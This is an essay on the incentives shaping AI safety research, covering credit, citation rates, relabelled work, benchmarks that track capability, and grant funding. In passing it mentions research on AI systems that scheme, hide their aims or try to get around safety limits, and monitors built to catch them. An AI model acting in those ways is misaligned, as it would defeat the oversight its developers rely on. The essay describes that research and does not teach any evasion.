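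Risky research may stay rare even where it is rewarded. According to *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019), successful risky projects are hard to repeat, so their leaders have little to pass on. Cautious scientists train students who can continue the same work and start their own groups. Early alignment research was hard to pass on because a long argument about superintelligence gives a doctoral student no obvious next experiment, whereas there are dozens to run with a method for training models from human preferences.

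### Biologists who raised the alarm about their own work

The risk is smaller for people who already lead the subject that worries them. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned him to object, and Berg put off the experiment. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues were the first to get bacteria to copy recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources). Berg might have done this first if he hadn't postponed his experiment.

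Scientists who pause their work alone risk losing priority to rivals, but not if everyone pauses. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists around the world to hold off on giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on inserting DNA from tumour viruses. Cohen and Boyer signed, as did James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The NIH turned their recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976.

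The signatories' careers did not visibly suffer. David Baltimore won a Nobel Prize in 1975, Daniel Nathans in 1978 and Berg in 1980, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The prizes were for discoveries made before the letter, so they aren't evidence that the warning helped, but they do show that leading biologists could warn about their own work and keep their standing. Their eminence probably protected them, as it did Bengio and Hinton, who had already won computing's highest prize when they spoke out about AI in 2023.

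For a while, the field suffered the harm that the devaluation argument predicts. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and members of Congress proposed laws to control the research. Watson came to regret having supported the moratorium. But Congress passed none of the bills, the NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s as experience suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared, and recombinant DNA became the basis of an industry.

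Most of the credit for recombinant DNA went to people who used the technique, and research on its safety gained much less. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, engineered a weakened strain of *E. coli* that could not survive outside the laboratory, but biologists had less need of it once the rules loosened. Berg and his colleagues had asked scientists to briefly delay a few experiments with a tool they controlled, and at Asilomar they left biological weapons off the agenda. Asking AI researchers to accept that their main method may be too dangerous to develop further would threaten far more of their work.

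### How much AI safety research there is

If credit attracts researchers, the number of safety papers should grow faster than AI research as a whole. It has, though the size of the field depends on what is counted as safety research. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched publication databases up to 2019 and found strong growth from 2015, mostly in interpretability. Their searches were so broad that the journal with the most technical safety papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. They found few papers on topics closer to the worry about losing control, such as whether people can interrupt an AI system.

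The largest recent count of AI safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes bias, explainability and robustness as well as alignment, but leaves out most work on privacy and public policy. Staff labelled a sample of articles, and ETO trained a classifier to sort the rest. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of AI research. Yearly output rose 312% over that period.

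ETO has since updated its tables to cover 2019 to 2024. In the *AI safety* table, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation for AI as a whole gives around 1.85 million, so safety's share is now about 3%. Some of the increase may come from improvements ETO made to its database between the two counts.

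*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post, gives a narrower and more recent count. It used a language model to sort every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on titles and abstracts. The count covers work on misalignment and the dangers of the most advanced models, with fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in separate categories.

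| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The biggest proportional jump came in 2024, the first full year of conferences that researchers could plan for after ChatGPT's release. Most of the new authors seem to come from outside the established safety community. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that could be checked. This fits the reward argument well, since established academics and their students joined quickly once the subject was respectable.

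Researchers joined some parts of the field much more than others. Over the whole period, the conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, but only 34 on scheming and 9 on control, which means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if it has harmful aims. Much of the work on scheming and control appears in reports and blog posts, which are not included in these counts.

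Language models attracted even more researchers. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on them from 2019 to 2024, with growth of 886%. An ambitious student who only wanted a fast-growing subject could have chosen language models without thinking about safety.

### Whether safety papers get more citations

In the 2018–2023 data, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. An earlier edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, gave 33 and 16. The lead may be shrinking because early papers collect the most citations and later ones lower the average, as Newman's model predicts. However, recent papers have also had less time to be cited.

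Part of the lead arises because Americans write a larger share of safety research than of AI research as a whole, and their AI papers generally get more citations than average. Comparing authors in the same country removes that effect. The figures below come from the safety table and ETO's matching table for all AI research, both for 2019 to 2024.

| Authors' country | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Ratio |
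|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 48.1 | 33.9 | 1.4 |
| China | 35.5 | 22.3 | 1.6 |
| United Kingdom | 37.8 | 34.2 | 1.1 |
| Germany | 32.3 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Canada | 39.8 | 30.0 | 1.3 |
| India | 13.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |

Safety papers are still cited more than AI papers overall in each of these countries, but by less than the worldwide ratio of 1.75. At several leading companies they are cited less. Microsoft's safety articles average 99.7 citations against 104.7 for all its AI articles, Meta's 70.5 against 112.2, and Nvidia's 61.2 against 102.7. Researchers there may already have other subjects that attract more attention.

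If the ratios in the table are a fair guide to the field premium, it would make up for what a researcher loses in a short move from a neighbouring subject, but not in a longer one. However, the ratios are averages, which a few famous papers can raise a lot without helping the typical newcomer. ETO also defines the field broadly, so many of these citations went to papers on explainability or bias by researchers who had not changed subject.

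### Taking the name without changing the work

A researcher who wants neither to resist a safety field nor to retrain for it can relabel their work as safety research. The references hardly change, so the relabelled paper faces almost no pivot penalty and still gets any field premium. Relabelling need not be dishonest. Someone who has studied unreliable classifiers for ten years may have results that safety researchers need, and a new title helps them find the work. But relabelling makes the field's growth hard to interpret. A classifier that identifies safety papers by their titles and abstracts will count a paper that uses the field's vocabulary, whether or not its author would have done the same experiments without the field.

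*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how this happened in interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing had been looking inside language models since about 2016. They held a workshop on the subject in 2018, and it became a regular track at their main conference in 2020. That year Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his work on image models. He wanted to distinguish his work from the popular method of highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer, which many people had begun to distrust.

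The distinction made sense in computer vision, but in 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where other researchers already had similar aims and methods. Many who followed came from outside the field, often because they feared that AI could destroy humanity. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums. The older community began complaining about reinvented methods when the newcomers started submitting to conferences.

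By then, whether a paper was called mechanistic depended more on who wrote it than on its methods. In the strict sense, a mechanistic explanation identifies the internal steps that cause a model's output, and researchers can test it by changing those steps. Many people now use the term for any study of a model's insides. In a popular guide, the researcher Neel Nanda counted a technique called activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with introducing it. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many researchers from the older community then adopted the name, both to show that they were part of the discussion and because students and funders wanted work in the subject.

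The name also affected who got credit for being first. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists on language models in 2021 or 2022. A student who relies on them will cite papers from those years as the origin of ideas that others had published earlier. A new name can therefore create some of the first-mover advantage that Newman found in new fields, even where an older literature exists. Established researchers lose credit this way, so their complaints fit the devaluation argument, but they can also be correct.

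Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and some tell the story differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports the newcomers' reply that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave, and says that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and with discoveries that excited the older researchers. They also warn that the safety community could lose interest and withdraw some of its funding. Transformer has since reported that Google DeepMind is pulling back from some of its mechanistic work. Researchers who had only relabelled their work as "mechanistic" could easily drop the label.

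### What safety benchmarks measure

Relabelling does more harm when ordinary progress in AI passes for progress in safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They combined the results of 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capabilities score for each of 26 chat models. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results that best captures how the models differ. The score accounted for 71% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher capabilities scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks, each scored so that higher meant safer.

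| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| GCG | It resists automatically generated attacks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
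| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure the first three safety benchmarks are hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely follow general capabilities. A group could train a larger model, report a better TruthfulQA score and call the work safety research. They give three reasons why people do this: work by a famous safety team counts as safety by association, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants.

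The choice of formula can decide which model looks better calibrated. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60%. But the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, includes a term *p*(1 − *p*) that depends on accuracy *p*. This term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure that leaves out this term.

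A high correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is worthless. If larger models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, that is an improvement, though one that would have happened without safety researchers. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either. WMDP's negative figure follows almost directly from its design, which rewards models for not knowing things. Several of the study's authors had helped create benchmarks it tested, and some of these did not come out well, including ETHICS, which was led by Dan Hendrycks, the senior author.

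In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already found the same problem in one part of BBQ, yet BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models.

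Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. One of these, R-Judge, measures how well a model can judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that called every record unsafe would score 0.69 (2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527)), which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored.

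Wang and colleagues also show how unstable these correlations can be. The correlation between general knowledge and a model's ability to recognise safe records was 0.85 among their first nine models and 0.16 among 20. Ren and colleagues tested 26 models, not many more, so their exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Their broad pattern is more reliable, because they found a similar one in a separate set of models without chat training.

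*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only known, predefined risks and 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates. These benchmarks suit the academic credit system because they produce a number that the next paper can beat. Finding a danger that nobody had thought of is harder to plan and to score.

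### Safety work under other names

Some researchers do the reverse of relabelling and help to make AI safer without calling their work safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a definition that would include them all, because it counts any work that prevents or reduces harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. The definition doesn't settle whether such work also helps with the most extreme risks.

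A doctoral student tried to estimate how much it helps in a 2020 post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. The student started from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. Let *C* be the share of their work that aims at capabilities and *S* the share that aims at the safety of present systems. Let *a* be the fraction of capabilities work that also helps present safety, and *b* the fraction of present safety work that also helps control much more advanced AI. The relevant share is then

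(*C* × *a* × *b*) + (*S* × *b*)

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 90%, *S* is 5%, *a* is 5% and *b* is 10%. The relevant share is then 0.95%, or about 855 people out of 90,000. The student assumed that such work is 80% less useful than research aimed directly at the problem, so these people are equivalent to 171 working directly on it. At the time, only 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and the student knew of 37 who worked on alignment full time. But if *b* is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 171 to 17. The student admitted that all the inputs were guesses.

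The examples are more convincing than the total. University researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave, and alignment researchers later built on it. The Stanford Center for AI Safety worked on many relevant problems without mentioning alignment or human-level AI. People doing such work get credit for it in their own fields, so they don't need a new field to be rewarded.

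Commenters who worked on alignment thought the estimate too generous. One guessed that the dedicated safety community had done about 70% of the valuable work. The same commenter noted that the student had listed nine academic contributions from two decades but considered two of that community's results from a single year more important. Another pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare well covered just because many academics study animals. Academics will probably solve the parts of the problem whose solutions also make AI more reliable or easier to understand, since other researchers already reward that work. They have less reason to work on AI systems that hide their aims, unless they set out to study that danger.

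## Who pays for safety research and what the money buys

Researchers may study a danger if somebody pays them to, even when their colleagues don't reward the work. In early 2022, private donors supplied almost all the money for AI safety. Governments, foundations and AI companies have since opened funding programmes to academics, but the largest grants still go to organisations outside universities.

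### The main programmes

The biggest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and bringing people into the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026.

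The largest grants it names went to non-profits. Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, got $160 million, and Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. The grant closest to academia is $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on safety. An ordinary professor had a better chance with a 2025 call, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which invited even people who had "barely thought about" the listed topics. According to *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP*, applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the call was partly an experiment to measure demand.

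The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic computer science, ran one programme dedicated to safety research, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It had deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024 and has since closed to applications. The NSF announced $10.9 million in awards in October 2023, and the news site ExecutiveGov reported 11 winning projects. Open Philanthropy gave the NSF $5 million for the programme, so the funding was only partly public.

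Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also funds safety research. Its main scheme, the Alignment Project, pools money from governments, foundations and companies, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Winners could also get cloud computing and advice from the institute's researchers, according to its page *The Alignment Project*. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* and *Grants* describe two smaller schemes.

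Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, focuses on academic research. It called safety science underfunded in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) and invited larger proposals in 2026.

Companies often pay for safety research with computing or access to their models, as well as with cash. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists cash grants from a fund that leading AI companies support. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a fellowship that gives outsiders stipends and use of OpenAI's models. Thinking Machines Lab offers credits for its own product, Tinker, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026). The largest gift comes from the chip maker Nvidia. Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250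 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026) names Imperial College London and a laboratory founded by Imperial, Oxford and UCL among the beneficiaries.

| Funder and programme | Amount | When | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety call | About $40 million | 2025 | Anything from model access to seed money for new organisations |
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million for 11 projects | 2023 | Basic research on making learning systems safe |
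| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27 million for 60 projects, at £50,000 to £1 million each | 2025–26 | Alignment research in any discipline |
| UK AI Security Institute, Systemic Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 each for 20 projects | 2024–25 | Protecting infrastructure and services that use AI |
| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 per project | From March 2025 | Work on misuse, cyber-attacks and safeguards |
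| Schmidt Sciences, AI Safety Science | $10 million for 27 projects | 2025 | Methods for testing language models |
| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or from $1 million to over $5 million, per project | 2026 | Explaining and measuring misalignment, and overseeing systems more capable than people |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | More than $5 million for 11 grantees | 2025 | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and tests of AI agents |
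| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | 2026 | Safety research on models that anyone can download |
| Nvidia | $250 million of computing over five years | From 2026 | Research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents |

### How far the money goes

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of public figures and best guesses, lists 11 philanthropic funders. Their entries add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Schmidt Sciences, which funds university work, accounts for only about 1% of the 2026 total, though Coefficient Giving and others also fund some university work.

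A professor deciding whether to apply would care more about the open calls. Those with a published total for 2025 add up to very roughly $100 million. That is about 7% of the $1.5 billion that US agencies other than defence spent on AI in 2021, according to *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023). Safety's share of all academic AI funding must be lower, because the $1.5 billion leaves out defence, company grants and every other government, and some of the safety money goes to non-profits. ETO counted about 3% of AI articles as safety research, so the field's share of funding may be roughly the same as its share of papers.

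The same donors often give more for AI research in general than for safety. OpenAI put £5.6 million, or about $7.5 million, into the Alignment Project. It had already promised $50 million in grants, computing and model access to a consortium with 15 founding academic partners for many kinds of research, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research*. Schmidt Sciences (2025) offered 28 scholars more than $18 million, nearly twice what its first safety programme gave out, for work that included building AI scientists and improving medical research.

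The average Alignment Project award is £450,000, or about $600,000. If a doctoral student costs a grant $100,000 a year, the award pays for two students for three years. That is enough to tempt a laboratory to add a safety project but too little to make it drop its other work. At $200,000 a year, the award is also well below the $1 million a year that Myers estimated for a modest change of topic in biomedicine, where changing topics costs more. Nvidia's gift is worth $50 million a year, more than any cash programme in the table, but it is chip time, which laboratories can't use to pay students.

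These programmes have so far taken little money from other researchers. The NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year in the early 2020s, so its safety awards totalled around 0.13% of one year's budget, and philanthropists covered part of that. A computer vision professor who lost a grant in these years almost certainly did not lose it to AI safety. Most of Coefficient Giving's money would probably not have gone to computer science otherwise.

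### How many people apply

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, so at most 7.5% of applicants succeeded. The institute's Systemic Safety Grants received over 300 applications for 20 awards, a success rate below 7%. By comparison, the NSF as a whole funded a little over a quarter of proposals in the early 2020s.

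Those rates exaggerate the competition, because a first-stage application takes much less work than a full NSF proposal. Of the Alignment Project's 101 full applicants, 59% won funding. The totals also include businesses and non-profits, and some academics apply for anything they might get. Even so, hundreds of research groups were willing to describe their work as alignment research to a panel of specialists, which suggests that most of the profession no longer sees the subject as a threat or an embarrassment.

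For academics seeking safety funding, the main shortage is now of people who can assess proposals. In 2022, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that safety donors were struggling to spend their money because there were so few good applicants. Coefficient Giving still says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, but it also says that its own staff's time is the main limit on its growth and that it expects to turn down many good proposals.

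Public money can also stop suddenly. When the Alignment Project announced its winners in February 2026, it promised to open another round that summer. It later wrote on its website that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who takes on a doctoral student commits to four or five years of support, and can't plan that around a programme that might run only once.

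### What each kind of funder rewards

Public programmes usually rely on established researchers to judge proposals, and those judges tend to favour work they recognise. The NSF ran its call through three of its computing divisions, so a proposal had to make sense as computer science. The Alignment Project assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. The feasibility and ability criteria favour people with a record in the methods they propose to use, so they suit a well-known economist with an idea about AI better than a recent graduate with a new theory of deception.

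The field also has few senior academics. According to Schmidt Sciences, the Alignment Project's advisory board consists of Bengio, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University and Andrea Lincoln of Boston University. Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the project's funders, and LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, won a grant. The advisory board guides strategy, while expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, so the overlap is not evidence of favouritism. But a newcomer might reasonably conclude that knowing these people helps in getting a grant.

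Philanthropists can move faster because they need fewer people to agree. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organisation approved Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation, whereas NSF reviews can take more than six months. But a researcher whose idea does not appeal to a handful of grantmakers has few other funders to approach.

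Those grantmakers often share a background. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the donors and organisations concerned with extreme risks to transhumanism, the rationalist community and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. They also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and has blamed its popularity on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer, which reported his comments, gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

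Donors with a strong view about risk reverse the incentive that the devaluation argument describes, because academics who take catastrophic risk seriously become easier to fund. This could also distort research, since applicants learn which fears to mention. These donors also pay for subjects that conferences neglect, such as AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered.

Schmidt Sciences lies between the two. Its first winners included both Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, so winners evidently did not have to accept the most extreme worries. Two of its rules make relabelling harder. In its 2026 call, it warns that benchmark proposals without "a credible validity argument" are unlikely to succeed. For the larger grants, it gives priority to projects that are clearly a main focus for the lead researcher.

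The same call limits indirect costs, the share that a university takes for buildings and administration, to 10% of the research costs. Large American universities often charge the government more than 50%. A $1 million grant would leave about $645,000 for research at a 55% rate and about $909,000 at 10%. A professor should therefore prefer $1 million from the foundation, while the university's managers, who have to pay for buildings and administration, may prefer $1 million from the government.

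### Company money and who depends on it

Company schemes tie researchers to the companies' products. A researcher who learns to run experiments with Tinker credits may keep paying for Tinker when the credits run out, and Nvidia gains if universities build their work around its chips. Companies also gain from research that makes models more reliable. They have less reason to pay for evidence that a product should not exist, but they do fund some work on uncomfortable subjects. The Frontier Model Forum's fund, for example, paid Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

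Ties between AI academics and technology companies are much older than these schemes. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the CVs of 135 computer scientists who worked on AI at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of those (58%) had at some point received a grant or fellowship from one of 14 large technology companies. Among academics who had published on AI ethics, the share was also 58%. When Abdalla and Abdalla counted jobs and internships as well, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had a financial tie.

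"The Grey Hoodie Project" compares technology companies' funding of academics with that of the tobacco industry, which paid for research to improve its image and find sympathetic experts. The comparison explains how companies could influence academics, but the CVs the paper examines show only that ties exist. A small fellowship from ten years ago counts as much as a laboratory's main grant. Researchers who criticise AI companies had ties about as often as their colleagues, so a tie alone doesn't reliably indicate a researcher's opinions.

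In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues found that industry's presence in natural language processing research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, and that a few companies accounted for most of it. These companies then sold the models that the field studied. A professor who needs their goodwill for access has a reason to avoid offending them, which supports the devaluation argument. But OpenAI and Anthropic also back the Alignment Project, so the same professor might please a sponsor by working on safety. Company ties therefore probably encourage work on making models behave well and discourage work on whether companies should build them.

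Philanthropy does not fully escape this problem, because much of it depends on AI companies' success. Campos and Schiff recount an early example of the link: Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, to Peter Thiel, then the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, who became DeepMind's first investor. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, had given nothing to safety by the end of 2025, but the funder bulletin forecasts that it will spend $250 million in 2026. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba presents this work as the foundation's next major programme.

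Far more money could follow. Stan (*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026) reported that a further $40 billion a year in donations depended on two stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Even a small fraction of that would be much larger than any programme open to academics today. Chen (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026) asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, have much of their wealth in AI. One respondent thought the chance of such a crash was "not that low".

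In theory, then, safety researchers who persuaded governments to slow AI down could shrink their own funding. Tallinn's priorities, which include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, show that donors do not always follow their financial interest. A more practical danger for academics is that a fall in share prices could end a research group's funding even if its results were good and the risk from AI had not changed.

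### The dispute over public grants

Some of the strongest objections to public funding came from people who wanted more safety research. In early 2022 the NSF asked for suggestions for subjects its Convergence Accelerator programme should support the following year. *Action*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, urged supporters of AI safety to coordinate their replies. It quoted the researcher Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who said that a group of grantees had earlier persuaded the NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, which led to $9 million in funding, some of it for her own research.

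Supporters cared about more than the money. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Action* said that NSF grants mark a subject as legitimate and might make policymakers take its results more seriously. Another thought that safety researchers exaggerated universities' bad incentives and undervalued having many more intelligent people working on the problem.

One opponent of the grants predicted that reviewers with prestigious qualifications but little understanding of the problem would dilute the field by funding academics who could "reframe their research" as safety. Others worried that a flood of papers that missed the point would damage the credibility supporters hoped to gain, or that universities would settle on today's methods and be slow to accept better ones. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said the people he knew who had taken government money regretted it every time, because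 it distorted their research. He thought agencies like the NSF had derailed whole fields, such as nanotechnology. He also argued that safety already had so much private money that the NSF could add little.

The last argument weakened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the Future Fund, one of the field's largest new donors. A supporter had warned in the discussion that the abundance could quickly reverse. Public money has also proved unreliable. In April 2025 the NSF cancelled grants on misinformation and disinformation after its priorities changed, so the topic that Dori-Hacohen had held up as a model lost its protection within four years.

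The NSF chose other subjects for the Convergence Accelerator, but it launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems a year after the appeal. The winning projects include safety-aware learning algorithms and two approaches to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Engineers had worked on safe reinforcement learning for years before anyone called it AI safety. This is roughly what the opponents predicted, though the NSF had asked for safe and resilient systems, and these researchers were qualified to build them. Their papers' relevance to AI safety depends on whether methods for keeping a robot within safe limits will also work on a system that understands the limits and tries to get around them.

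Private money has not prevented relabelling either. During the dispute, one participant suggested asking the NSF to fund only mechanistic interpretability, arguing that such concrete work left less room to go astray. Saphra and Wiegreffe later found relabelling in that field too. Researchers seem to relabel their work to match what is well funded and popular, regardless of who provides the funding.

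### What the grants have bought so far

The Alignment Project's winners are more varied than the NSF's and come from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science. The institute describes three of the 60 projects in detail. One is "Scientist AI", which LawZero is building because its founder is afraid of advanced AI. In this system, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and the developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of hidden aims.

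The other two apply tools their leaders already had. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They will study, among other things, how designers could influence an AI system by choosing what it remembers and forgets, an option economists don't have with people. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford will test a training method that Silverstein helped develop. The method's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which may make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

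Money seems to attract established researchers most easily when they can keep their research agenda. Economists and physicists lose nothing if deep learning's reputation suffers, and they avoid much of the pivot penalty by using methods they know. But they risk choosing the part of the problem that fits the method. Silverstein and Ganguli will also test whether a change to the transformer's design speeds up training and improves performance. Any AI company would welcome that result, whether or not it made the models safer.

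## Jobs, training and pay

A grant pays for a few years of research, but a student choosing a subject also has to think about later jobs. AI safety had the equivalent of roughly 600 full-time technical researchers in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. Another 500 people worked on policy and other non-technical subjects, up from about 100. These are estimates, and the split between companies, non-profits and universities is less clear, partly because it is hard to count a professor with one safety student and four others.

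### Training before the doctorate

Many newcomers start outside universities, in programmes that pair them with experienced safety researchers. Applications to one such programme, MATS, rose about twentyfold in three years. For summer 2026, it had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, an admission rate of 5.5% (MATS, 2026). Transformer had already described the programme as nearly as competitive as Harvard. But most people could fill in the form in an hour or two, and according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the applicants had applied before.

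MATS offers its fellows good terms by academic standards. They now get $19,200, free housing and $24,000 worth of computing for a summer of about 12 weeks. The stipend comes to $1,600 a week, roughly twice what a typical American doctoral student gets. MATS reported in January 2026 that about three quarters of fellows then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

Getting into MATS is partly luck. In its analysis, the whole application explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Coding test scores predicted who got a place but had almost no correlation with the ratings, although correlations are weaker among people who have already been selected. References from people at safety organisations were the most useful, much as a referee from the target field seemed to help doctoral applicants who were changing subject. A student who knows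 nobody in the field is therefore at a disadvantage here too.

Late in 2026, 75% of MATS alumni who had finished before that year were working in AI alignment, transparency and security. The employers MATS lists for more than 200 alumni include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and non-profits such as Redwood Research. The list is incomplete, but it includes no universities. MATS's analysts warn that its alumni survey is voluntary and that more successful alumni are more likely to answer it, so any percentage based on it is probably too high.

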